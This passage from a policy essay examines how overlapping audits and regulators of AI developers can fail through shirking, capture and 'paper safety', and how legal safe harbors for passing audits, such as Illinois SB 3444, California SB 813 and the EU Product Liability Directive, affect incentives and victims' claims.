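A developer that expects an auditor to catch its mistakes may test less or launch sooner. Sagan called this overcompensation. Sam Peltzman had similarly argued in 1975 that drivers took more risks once regulators required safer cars.

The most troubling example is the space shuttle *Challenger*, whose booster rockets had two rubber seals, called O-rings, in each joint. *When Failure is an Option* (Downer, 2009) describes how NASA knew the rings were unreliable but felt confident because every ring had a backup. On a flight in April 1985, hot gas burned through the first ring in one joint, but the second ring held. The backup probably saved that crew, but it also made it easier for NASA to keep flying. Nine months later, both rings in a joint failed and seven astronauts died.

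For AI releases, the effect of an added check depends on how much developers change their behavior in response. In the earlier example, a regulator missed 20 percent of unsafe models, and adding an auditor whose misses were moderately correlated with the regulator's cut that to 13.3 percent. If developers reacted by letting the share of unsafe proposals rise from 2 to 3 percent, as many unsafe models would reach the public as before. If the auditor's misses were unrelated to the regulator's, the share would have to rise to almost 7 percent to cancel the benefit.

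People often compensate less than this argument requires. Alma Cohen and Liran Einav found in 2003 that American seat-belt laws reduced deaths, with no sign that drivers became more reckless. But a driver who crashes gets hurt, while most of the harm from an AI catastrophe would fall on strangers. Developers also compete to release first, so they have a stronger reason than drivers to respond to an added safeguard by moving faster.

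A second check can also create new dangers. Sagan worried that each new guard might be working for the attackers, and in Ghaffarzadegan's simulation this problem made security fall as managers hired more people. Downer makes the same point with an imaginary aircraft that can fly on one engine. Each engine has a 10 percent chance of failing on a flight, and one in ten failures is an explosion that destroys the plane. With two engines, the chance of disaster is about 2.8 percent. With four, it rises to 3.9 percent because more engines can explode.

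An auditor who reads how somebody got a model to help with a bioweapon is one more person who could leak the method or lose a laptop. The on-premises rule in the Illinois act reduces this risk. Bunn noted that a larger guard force could also reduce the insider threat, because it has enough people to ensure that nobody performs a critical task alone.

### Paperwork that replaces judgment

On September 2, 2006, a British reconnaissance plane, Nimrod XV230, caught fire over Afghanistan and exploded, killing all 14 people aboard. Fuel had escaped and ignited on a hot pipe. Design changes made decades earlier had created the danger, and a safety review finished the year before the crash should have found it. Charles Haddon-Cave, a lawyer, led the official inquiry and published *The Nimrod Review* in 2009.

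The safety review was a "safety case", meant to identify anything that could destroy the aircraft and show that somebody had dealt with it. It took nearly four years and cost over £400,000, according to a passage quoted in the London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance*. BAE Systems, the manufacturer, did most of the analysis. A project team at the Ministry of Defence managed the work and completed the last phase, and the company QinetiQ was the independent adviser.

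According to the inquiry's executive summary, BAE left 40 percent of the hazards "Open" and 30 percent "Unclassified", including the fire hazard from the hot pipe, but gave the impression at the handover meetings that it had finished the job. The project team didn't read the reports carefully, and later classed the fire risk as "Tolerable". QinetiQ signed off on BAE's work without having read any of the reports. Nearly everyone assumed that the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for 30 years.

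Each organization could point to another that was supposed to have checked. QinetiQ never clarified its role, and the ministry's team, in Haddon-Cave's words, "outsourced its thinking". Similarly, under the Illinois act, it could happen that nobody asks whether the virology test measures anything useful. The developer's board might rely on the auditor's report, the auditor might leave the company to judge whether its framework is adequate, and the Attorney General might see "substantial compliance" and move on to other cases.

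In a 2017 speech, *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, Haddon-Cave called this "paper safety" and said safety cases had become positively dangerous because they lulled people into a false sense of security. Audits of safety cases had tended to examine process rather than substance. He quoted a railway inspector who complained at an earlier inquiry that auditors "tended to chase paper trails" and seldom asked whether the safety case itself was adequate. This is a serious warning for compliance audits of AI developers, which examine process by design.

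The stronger charge against the Nimrod safety case is that, once finished, it made everyone less alert. The inquiry did not find that the paperwork caused the fire, and even without a safety case, the aircraft would have kept flying with the same fault. In November 2004, while the safety case was still being prepared, a hot-air duct ruptured on another Nimrod. Haddon-Cave thought this should have been a wake-up call. People might have investigated more thoroughly if they hadn't believed that a large safety review already covered the problem, though nobody can know that.

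Haddon-Cave also called safety cases "invaluable tools" and wanted to keep them. He proposed replacing the existing form with a shorter "risk case", written in-house with help from the people who fly and repair the aircraft. The name was meant to stop authors from assuming the conclusion. According to Defence Equipment and Support, the ministry's procurement body, the ministry also set up an independent regulator, the Military Aviation Authority. So the inquiry into a failure of overlapping checks led to better-defined checks, including a new one.

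### Delay and fixed costs

An added check takes staff away from other work, as when nurses spend 107 hours checking 1,000 doses. Frontier developers employ few people who can tell whether a biological safeguard works, and an auditor will want to talk to those people. If two examiners ask for similar evidence in different formats, they have to prepare it twice, perhaps in the weeks when they should be testing a new model. Delay was also the largest cost of a second check in the earlier cost-benefit calculation.

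Fixed costs weigh more on smaller companies. A $2 million audit is 0.4 percent of revenue for a developer with sales of $500 million, and 0.002 percent for one with sales of $100 billion. The US Government Accountability Office reported in 2006 that the smallest public companies paid a median of $1.14 in financial audit fees for every $100 of revenue, while the largest paid 13 cents. Heavy compliance costs can protect the leading companies from competitors, which may be one reason some large developers have readily accepted regulation.

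A revenue threshold addresses much of this. Congress exempted small public companies in 2010 from having an auditor attest to their internal financial controls, and the Illinois audit applies only to companies with more than $500 million in revenue. But a small company can build a dangerous model, and the more a legislature exempts small firms, the more it relies on the assumption that only rich ones can cause a catastrophe. A better way to save money would be for both examiners to use the same test records and draw their own conclusions. This would exempt no one, though an error in the shared records would mislead both examiners.

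### Why public agencies overlap

The classic defense of overlap in government is a 1969 article by the political scientist Martin Landau, "Redundancy, Rationality, and the Problem of Duplication and Overlap". Landau described an airplane that made an emergency landing after something went wrong with the rudder. The pilot explained afterwards that other features of the aircraft had made up for it. Landau thought government needed backups too, because an organization with no duplication fails as soon as any part of it does. Reformers of the time treated duplication between agencies as waste. Landau pointed out that duplication in the US Constitution is deliberate, with two legislative chambers, separate branches and state governments alongside the federal one.

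Landau's argument relied on multiplying independent failure rates, and this is its weakest point. Jonathan Bendor's *Parallel Systems* (1985), a study of public transit agencies in three American metropolitan areas, strengthened the argument by showing that overlap can make a system more reliable even when failures are partly correlated. Rivalry also mattered. In Minneapolis–St. Paul, two agencies backed different kinds of transit and criticized each other's studies, so legislators heard objections that a single planner would have had little reason to raise.

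This is the best reply to the argument about shirking, but it applies only to some kinds of overlap. The transit agencies worked harder because each stood to gain by exposing the other's mistakes. QinetiQ had no such motive, and neither does an auditor who hopes the developer will hire it again. Examiners have a reason to relax when they share the blame for a failure, but a reason to try harder when they can win credit by catching each other's errors. The repeat measurements in Gujarat may have had a similar effect on the auditors there. But rivalry will probably also lead examiners to stop more safe models, because they earn credit by finding problems.

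### When the only check fails

The single agency looks strong partly because it is assumed to have good information, honest staff and enough time. The US Federal Aviation Administration's (FAA) 2017 certification of Boeing's 737 MAX shows what can happen without them. Boeing later admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the agency about software that could push the plane's nose down. Pilots' manuals omitted the software, which helped cause a crash in Indonesia that killed 189 people in October 2018.

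The FAA then acted too late. Its analysts estimated that the fleet could have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime if the problem wasn't fixed, but the agency let the planes fly while Boeing worked on a fix. A second plane crashed in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 157 people. China grounded the aircraft the next day, the European Union a day later, and the FAA the day after that.

Having several national regulators review the Boeing 737 MAX helped only after the plane was grounded. Foreign authorities had relied heavily on the FAA when they first approved it, so their approvals were closer to checks primed by the FAA's decision than to independent ones. European officials carried out a much fuller review of their own before letting the MAX fly again.

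The effort model can also include capture, in which an agency comes to serve the industry it oversees. Suppose each examiner has a 20 percent chance of being captured, and a captured examiner catches nothing. A single examiner that would otherwise catch 80 percent now catches 64 percent on average. Two examiners who rely on each other, and each catch 50 percent when not captured, also catch 64 percent together if their chances of capture are independent. The pair does better than the single examiner if the risk of capture is above 20 percent, and worse if it is below.

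At the break-even point the averages are equal, but the single examiner leaves a 20 percent chance of no protection at all, compared with 4 percent for the pair. A developer that knew it had captured the only examiner could also start proposing much riskier releases. The comparison overstates the pair's protection if the same lobbying or job offers would capture both examiners, which is likely when only a few companies employ people with the relevant expertise.

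### Limiting the harm from overlap

Airlines have dealt with a version of this problem. Downer describes a three-engine airliner whose engines failed together because the same maintenance staff left the same seals out of all three. To fly twin-engine planes across wide oceans, an airline must now have different people do the same maintenance job on each engine. The engines were already redundant, and the rule stops one person's mistake from disabling both.

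If an AI regulator tests the model while the auditor checks the records, as in the earlier example, neither can leave its work to the other. But dividing the duties completely also removes the redundancy, because only one of them examines each question. Repeat checks like those in Gujarat would be an inexpensive compromise. If the auditor did not know which parts of its work the regulator would repeat, it would have to do all of them properly.

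Separate reports would also help. If the regulator and the auditor each sent the Attorney General a conclusion before seeing the other's, neither could adopt the other's view unnoticed, and the Attorney General would see any disagreement and have the power to act on it. Only 36 of the 3,563 checks were independent, which shows how little an instruction to check independently may achieve if the procedure lets people confer first.

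Responsibility has to be assigned before anything goes wrong. Haddon-Cave's inquiry singled out ten people for criticism, but only three years after the crash. A statute could require one named person to sign for each judgment, including whether the framework is adequate, which the Illinois act leaves with no outside examiner. It could also require that flaws be planted in the records or the model and that each examiner be scored individually on the ones it misses. In the effort model, this removes the reason to shirk, because an examiner that works harder gets full credit for the extra flaws it catches, even if a partner would have caught them too.

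Planted flaws can make auditors seem more careful than they are, because an auditor who suspected a test would look harder than usual. Bunn notes a similar weakness in the mock attacks used to test guards at American nuclear plants, where the guards know when a test is taking place. The regulator would therefore have to mix planted flaws into ordinary audits without warning. Personal responsibility can also make a regulator too cautious. A regulator who will be blamed for a dangerous release, but not for keeping a useful model from the public, has a strong reason to keep refusing approval, and that problem is just as bad with one check as with two.

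## What passing an audit should count for in court

Suppose an auditor spends six weeks at a developer's offices, confirms that staff ran every test in the safety framework, and reports substantial compliance. Eighteen months later, someone uses the developer's model to shut down a hospital network. Patients die and their families sue. The developer's lawyers submit the audit report to the court, and the outcome may depend on how much weight the law gives it.

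A safe harbor reduces or removes liability for those who meet stated conditions, which can include passing an audit. If it fully protects developers that pass, lawsuits no longer serve as a second check on the audit. That check is most useful when an auditor has approved something dangerous, but in those cases the developer would have a clean report and be protected from liability. Developers that failed their audits would remain fully liable, although their auditors had already found a problem.

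### How much weight a clean report can carry

A legislature has at least five designs to choose from, which the table ranks from the strongest protection to the weakest.

| Design | Effect of a passed audit | How victims can still win |
|---|---|---|
| Full immunity | The court dismisses the case | They can't, unless the law makes exceptions |
| Affirmative defense | The company wins if it proves that it met the conditions | By showing that it didn't meet them |
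| Rebuttable presumption | The court starts from the conclusion that the company took reasonable care | By producing enough evidence of carelessness |
| Evidence of care | The jury weighs the report with everything else | By persuading the jury despite the report |
| No effect | The report doesn't help the company | By proving an ordinary case |

Immunity and an affirmative defense give almost the same protection to a company that actually passed its audit. The main difference is that a company relying on the defense has to prove it met the conditions, so victims can at least challenge its evidence.

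The strength of a presumption depends on what it takes to overcome it. In a negligence suit, the victims already have to prove that the company took too little care, so a presumption that ordinary evidence of carelessness can defeat changes little. Texas has a stronger presumption in suits over defective products. If a product met a mandatory federal safety standard for the danger in question, the court presumes that the manufacturer is not liable. To overcome this, the victims have to show that the standard was inadequate to protect the public from unreasonable risks, or that the manufacturer withheld relevant information from the government or misrepresented it.

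A similar rule for AI audits would give victims a reason to ask whether the developer's virology test measured anything useful, but only after they had been harmed and at their own expense.

A legislature could also let a failed audit count against a developer without letting a passed one count in its favor. American courts already treat safety statutes somewhat similarly. In most states, violating one without an excuse is negligence in itself, while obeying one is only evidence of care. Under this rule for audits, every developer would still face the full threat of a lawsuit, whatever its auditor had missed.

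The drawback of this rule is that no developer would volunteer for an audit that could only hurt it in court. The rule therefore makes sense only for compulsory audits, and even then it could give developers another reason to promise less testing in their frameworks and to press auditors to leave small deviations out of the report.

### Two other meanings of "safe harbor"

AI researchers often use "safe harbor" to mean something else. In 2024, Shayne Longpre and colleagues asked AI companies to promise not to sue or suspend outsiders who probe their models in good faith. This kind of safe harbor adds a check, because more people can look for flaws without risking a lawsuit or the loss of their accounts. It does not affect what victims can recover from the developer.

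The phrase can also mean that a company may comply with one law by following an equivalent one, as Illinois's SB 315 allows for certain federal standards. The law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026) explains that a federal standard qualifies only if it matches the state's requirements, including those for assessing catastrophic risk and hiring an independent auditor. A developer that chooses the federal standard but falls short of it violates the Illinois act. Choosing the federal standard doesn't change the number of checks the developer faces.

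OpenAI asked California for a similar arrangement in August 2025. *The Safe Harbor Trap* (nomadsvagabonds, 2025) reports that the company's global affairs chief, Chris Lehane, wrote to Governor Newsom that developers complying with emerging federal and international frameworks should have a safe harbor from the state's rules. OpenAI presented this as harmonization, while the post called it regulatory arbitrage. Either description could be right, depending on whether the replacement rules are as demanding as California's.

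### The price of immunity in Shavell's example

Shavell's model of using a safety standard and liability together gives an estimate of what is lost by granting immunity. When each party has $80,000 in assets and a 90 percent chance of being sued, the best standard to use alongside liability required only $70 of spending on care.

A party able to cause $100,000 of harm expects to lose $72,000 if an accident happens (90 percent of everything it owns), so it spends about $88.80 on care, well above the $70 standard. That leaves about $14 of expected harm. If the legislature then grants immunity to anyone who meets the standard, the party spends only $70. It saves about $19, and expected harm rises to $91.

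The party also avoids about $10 in expected damages, so it gains roughly $29 in all. Its potential victims lose about $87, because they face $77 more in expected harm and no longer receive the $10. Across all the parties in the example, the average combined cost of care and harm rises from $94.73 to about $120.

Most of that loss comes from attaching immunity to a standard designed to work alongside lawsuits. The regulator chose $70 because lawsuits would push the more dangerous parties further. Had it known that compliance would bring immunity, it would have set the standard at $86.12, and the average cost would have been $96.12, only $1.39 more than under joint use. A legislature that wants to protect companies that pass an audit therefore has to make the audit harder to pass. Immunity would fit the Illinois audit especially badly, because the developer writes the framework and would in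 effect set the standard it must meet to gain immunity.

The same model can represent weaker designs as a lower chance of having to pay. The comparison is rough because in Shavell's model the party pays for harm however careful it was, whereas a presumption of reasonable care matters only under negligence. The figures below are for the party that could cause $100,000 of harm.

| Chance of having to pay after an accident | Spending on care | Expected harm |
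|---|---|---|
| 90% (no protection) | $88.80 | $14 |
| 45% | $81.90 | $28 |
| 22.5% | $75.00 | $56 |
| Below about 14% | $70.00 | $91 |

A presumption that defeated half of all lawsuits would double the expected harm, although the party would still spend well above the minimum. If the presumption defeated more than about 85 percent of them, the party would take only as much care as it would with full immunity.

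For a catastrophe that costs a hundred times what the developer owns, immunity makes much less difference to safety, because the threat of damages does little to make the developer more careful. But the victims would lose whatever the developer could have paid them.

### The case for protecting companies that pass

Companies want to know in advance what the law requires, and Kolstad and colleagues, in their work on legal uncertainty, give a sound economic reason to tell them. One developer in the earlier example should ideally spend $40 million on care but thinks a court might demand anything from $20 million to $60 million. If each extra $10 million of care removes about 63 percent of the remaining expected harm, the developer spends about $37.8 million and expects to pay another $6.9 million in damages. If the legislature guaranteed that the developer would owe no damages if it spent $40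 million, it would spend exactly that.

The legislature would do more damage by setting this voluntary safe harbor too low than too high, because a low requirement makes the developers who join less careful, while a high one may simply attract nobody. If the requirement were $30 million, the developer would cut its spending to that amount, and expected harm would rise from about $12 million to $27 million. If it were $50 million, the developer would ignore the offer, because risking liability in court would cost it only about $44.7 million in total.

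Legal protection can also persuade companies to accept audits they are free to refuse. The audits under California's SB 813 are voluntary, according to the office of Senator Jerry McNerney, the bill's author. Suppose an audit costs $2 million and a developer expects to pay $20 million in damages over the life of a model. If a clean report counts only as evidence and reduces those damages by 5 percent, it saves $1 million and isn't worth buying for that reason alone. A presumption that reduced them by 25 percent would save $5 million, so the developer would agree to the audit.

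Careless companies would gain the most, since they expect to pay the most. A developer facing $100 million in damages would save $25 million. This partly answers the worry that the companies most in need of a voluntary audit are the least likely to ask for one. If a careless developer must fix its testing to pass, the protection probably improves safety somewhat. But if it can pass without changing anything, the law gives the largest reward to the company most likely to hurt somebody.

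The reward also makes it harder for auditors to be honest, because a company that stands to save $25 million has a strong reason to look for a lenient auditor. In Gujarat, auditors reported false readings for much smaller fees. A legislature that gives companies legal protection for passing an audit therefore needs stricter rules on who chooses and pays the auditor than one that treats the report only as information.

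A dated audit report can help jurors avoid hindsight by showing what people knew before the disaster. Supporters of protection can also cite this benefit, but courts can get it by admitting the report as ordinary evidence and leaving the decision to the jury.

### What courts do with compliance now

Long before anyone audited an AI company, American judges settled that following common practice does not by itself protect a defendant from liability. In March 1928, two tugs lost their coal barges in a gale off the New Jersey coast. Neither tug had a working radio to receive the weather reports that would have sent it into harbor. The owner argued that tug companies did not generally supply radios. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), Judge Learned Hand held the tugs liable anyway. Common practice is usually reasonable, Hand wrote, but "a whole calling may have unduly lagged" in adopting new devices,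 so courts must ultimately decide what is required.

The same objection applies to an audit that compares a company only with what most AI developers do.

Obeying a safety law is not a complete defense. The American Law Institute's *Restatement of Torts*, a summary of case law that judges often follow, has long stated that compliance does not prevent a finding of negligence if a reasonable person would have taken more precautions. Even detailed federal regulation may not change this. In 1974, tests found plutonium on the body and in the apartment of Karen Silkwood, who worked at a Kerr-McGee plutonium plant in Oklahoma. Federal investigators found only one violation by the company during the incident, a failure to record the dates of two urine samples. A jury still awarded Silkwood's estate $10 million in punitive damages, and in 1984 the Supreme Court held that federal nuclear law did not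 rule out such an award.

Medical devices are different because in 1976 Congress barred states from imposing safety requirements "different from, or in addition to" the federal ones. The Supreme Court has twice decided how this affects patients' lawsuits against manufacturers, and the results depended on how thoroughly the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had examined the device.

In *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996), a pacemaker failed because of a faulty wire. The FDA had cleared the device after a short review of whether it was substantially equivalent to one already on the market. These reviews took about 20 hours on average, and the Supreme Court described them as "focused on equivalence, not safety". The Court let the patient sue. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), a balloon catheter burst in a patient's artery. The catheter had gone through full premarket approval, which took about 1,200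 hours on average and required the FDA to find a reasonable assurance that the device was safe and effective. The Court barred the patient's main claims, although people can still sue a manufacturer for breaking the federal requirements.

By this comparison, the Illinois audit looks much more like the 20-hour review, because the auditor checks a developer against its own framework, similar to how the FDA checked the pacemaker against an older device. A court should therefore accept a clean compliance report as evidence that staff ran the promised tests, but not that those were the right tests. An adequacy audit by an independent body with full access to the model would deserve more weight, perhaps a presumption in the developer's favor, which victims could overcome by showing that the developer withheld information or that the tests were inadequate.

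Thorough review doesn't always protect a company from lawsuits. The FDA examines new drugs at least as closely as devices, but in *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009) the Supreme Court let a musician who had lost an arm after an injection sue over the warnings on an FDA-approved label. Congress had not passed a preemption clause for prescription drugs as it had for devices, and the company could have strengthened the warning without waiting for approval. An AI developer is usually in the same position, because no auditor forbids it to run more tests.

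Nuclear power also combines limited liability with demanding regulation. Federal law caps what the industry pays after an accident, and operators need a detailed license. Gabriel Weil argued that AI isn't ready for a similar arrangement, because experts know reasonably well which rules prevent nuclear accidents but have no such consensus on AI. According to PPC Land (2026), Weil told Politico that having government cover the most extreme AI risks without comparable regulation would be "like giving up on policy for mitigating those risks".

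### California drops its shield

SB 813 began near the top of the ranking and ended near the bottom. The March 2025 draft gave companies an affirmative defense if a private body designated by the Attorney General had certified the AI model or application that caused the injury. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis, *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025), called this "near total immunity" because it excepted only intentional misconduct. The bill's sponsor, an organization called Fathom, hoped to become one of the certifying bodies.

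The defense would have protected the developer of a certified product and everyone who used it. The committee gave the example of a company that buys a certified driving system, notices serious safety problems and puts the cars on the road anyway. If a car killed a pedestrian, the family could not sue the company or the developer. The committee also saw that businesses using certified AI would have a reason to avoid looking for dangers, so that nobody could later show they had acted intentionally.

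One objection to the draft was that the certifying bodies would compete for customers by lowering their standards. The Attorney General could revoke a body's designation, but a coalition of consumer and technology-policy groups complained that a developer would keep its protection even after the Attorney General had begun to do so. These objections are persuasive because the draft gave companies such full protection for a certificate that nobody had yet shown to be worth much.

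Supporters, including a group of academics and civil society experts, answered that AI changes too quickly for traditional agencies and that independent experts could update safety standards faster. That is a good argument for outside auditors but a weaker one for making their customers immune from lawsuits. The Consumer Attorneys of California, who opposed the bill, pointed out that judges could already consider a good certification standard when deciding what care was reasonable.

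Senator McNerney agreed to replace the defense with a rebuttable presumption of reasonable care for developers only. Victims could overcome it by introducing "admissible evidence the court finds contrary to the presumption", according to the California Senate Appropriations Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025). Victims in a negligence case have to produce such evidence anyway, so the presumption was probably a much weaker protection than it sounded. The committee thought it might still make trials more complex, and put staff costs at about $10,500 for each day in court.

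By January 2026 the presumption had disappeared from the bill's main provisions. The technology trade group TechNet objected that the framework now "lacks clear incentives", according to a Senate floor analysis from that month. The version Governor Newsom signed treats an audit only as evidence. In the final text reproduced by GovBuddy, the provision mentions that someone performed an audit but not whether the company passed, so a victim could presumably use a bad report as readily as the company could use a good one. Under another provision, failing to meet a standard doesn't create liability by itself, so California did not adopt the one-way rule.

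OpenAI supported the final bill even though it contained no legal shield, while the Business Software Alliance, a trade association, opposed it, arguing that it would create conflicting rules, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026). OpenAI's support doesn't prove that developers will volunteer for audits without legal protection, since supporting a voluntary framework commits a company to little.

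### The Illinois shield that failed

Illinois legislators considered a much stronger liability shield in the same session that they passed the SB 315 audit requirement. Senator Bill Cunningham introduced the bill, SB 3444, in February 2026. According to BillTrack50 (2026), it would have protected a developer from liability for a critical harm that the developer had not caused intentionally or recklessly, as long as the developer had published a safety protocol and a transparency report. The protection would have ended if the federal government adopted overlapping requirements.

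A critical harm meant death or serious injury to at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion in property damage. PPC Land explains that the harm had to involve a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or a model that did something criminal without meaningful human intervention. Strangely, a developer whose carelessness helped an attacker seriously injure 99 people with a chemical weapon could have owed all of them damages, but would have owed nothing if the attacker had seriously injured one more.

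A shield limited to catastrophes fits Shavell's analysis only if it covers only harms far beyond what a company can pay, since liability does little to prevent those. The $1 billion threshold was too low for the largest developers, which can pay that much. A developer able to pay $50 billion would have escaped damages for careless disasters costing between $1 billion and $50 billion, which are large enough to frighten its managers and small enough for it to pay in full.

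SB 3444's conditions for immunity were also weak. No outsider had to audit the protocol or the report, and the developer could redact both. A developer could also satisfy the bill by giving a federal agency access to its models for evaluation, or by agreeing to be bound by the European Union's safety requirements for the most capable models. For the European option, the bill's summary required only agreement to the rules, which is easier than following them. The bill combined two kinds of safe harbor, because a developer that complied with an equivalent standard would have satisfied the bill and so gained immunity from lawsuits.

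OpenAI sent a member of its global affairs team to testify for the bill. A company spokesperson said it supported "approaches like this" because they reduced the risk of serious harm while letting people and businesses use the technology. Anthropic opposed the bill. Cesar Fernandez, who runs the company's state government relations, called it a "get-out-of-jail-free card against all liability" (Munis, 2026, *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic’s latest battleground*). This was a slight overstatement, since reckless developers would still have been liable.

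Legal experts were also critical. Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, told Munis that liability for highly dangerous activities usually doesn't depend on the defendant's state of mind, so a company can be liable without fault. SB 3444 would have excused even negligence. Weil called the bill's approach "pretty indefensible".

Cunningham said in April that the final version was very unlikely to contain sweeping liability relief. The bill went back to the Senate's Assignments committee on May 22 and had not passed. Lehane later said that OpenAI's blanket support had been an oversight and that the company had never supported the liability shield, according to WIRED's *Illinois Lawmakers Just Passed America’s Strongest AI Safety Bill*. This is hard to reconcile with the testimony, because the shield was the bill's central provision. *Pritzker signs bill mandating third-party safety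 audits of AI models* (Zimmermann, 2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic both later endorsed SB 315. SB 315 gives developers no protection from victims' lawsuits.

### Narrower defenses in Congress, Texas and Colorado

In June 2025, Senator Cynthia Lummis of Wyoming introduced a federal bill, the Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise (RISE) Act, that would protect developers whose tools professionals use in their work. If a doctor relied on an AI model and misdiagnosed a patient, the patient could still sue the doctor but generally not the developer. To qualify, the developer would have to publish details of how it designed and tested the model and tell professionals about its known weaknesses.

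The RISE Act doesn't require an audit, so the professional would be the remaining check. This makes some sense for a diagnosis, because a doctor can compare the model's answer with the patient and could lose their license over a mistake. Relying on a professional would make no sense for a model that helps someone make a pathogen, since no professional would review the output before that person used it. The bill mostly excludes such cases because it is limited to professional services.

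Texas's AI law, in force since January 2026, bans certain intentional uses of AI, such as encouraging people to harm themselves, but gives companies a defense if they discover a violation themselves. The discovery can come, for example, from a company's own adversarial testing, or from an internal review if the company substantially follows a recognized risk framework such as the one published by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The defense rewards companies for looking for violations, the opposite of the incentive that the California committee found in SB 813. But it applies only when the Texas Attorney General sues under the act, not when victims bring ordinary negligence suits.

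Colorado's AI law, as passed in 2024, used two designs from the ranking. It concerned discrimination by AI systems that help decide who gets a job, a loan or a home. A company that met the law's duties, such as assessing a system's effects, would get a rebuttable presumption that it had used reasonable care. A company that broke the law would have an affirmative defense if it had found and corrected the violation itself and followed the NIST framework or an equivalent. Legislators postponed the law in 2025, before it took effect. It too left enforcement to the Attorney General, so neither protection would have decided a victim's own negligence case.

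### Presumptions for the victims in Europe

The European Union uses presumptions mainly to help the person suing. Its revised Product Liability Directive covers software, including AI systems, and applies to products that reach the market after December 9, 2026. Even a careful manufacturer is liable for harm that its defective product causes, but victims normally have to prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused their injury. Tran (2026), in *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law*, describes the directive as part of a wider effort to correct the disadvantages that people harmed by AI face in gathering evidence.

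Under the directive, a court must presume that a product was defective if the victim shows that the product did not meet a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent that kind of harm. The court must do the same if the company fails to disclose relevant evidence when ordered to, or if an obvious malfunction caused the damage. Where technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, victims may need to show only that a defect, or its connection to the harm, is likely. The company can try to rebut each of these presumptions.

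A company that complied with every safety requirement gets no matching presumption in its favor. Courts consider the requirements when deciding whether a product was defective, but compliance is a full defense only if the law itself required the defect. This is close to the one-way rule, although a good record still has some value as evidence.

The directive has limits that matter for large disasters. Only individuals can claim, and they can claim for death, injury, psychological harm, lost data and damage to property that they don't use solely for work. A power company can't claim for revenue it loses in a cyberattack. But a developer can't reduce its liability by showing that a third party, such as the attacker, also contributed to the harm. When a user has jailbroken a model, this rule would help victims more than American law does, as long as they can prove that the model's safeguards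 were defective.

Courts haven't yet decided whether a duty to follow a published safety framework counts as a mandatory product safety requirement. If it does, an audit report listing a skipped test could be enough for a court to presume the product was defective, provided the test was meant to prevent the kind of harm that occurred. Victims with a plausible case can also ask the court to order the developer to disclose the report, and a developer that refused would face the same presumption for that reason alone.
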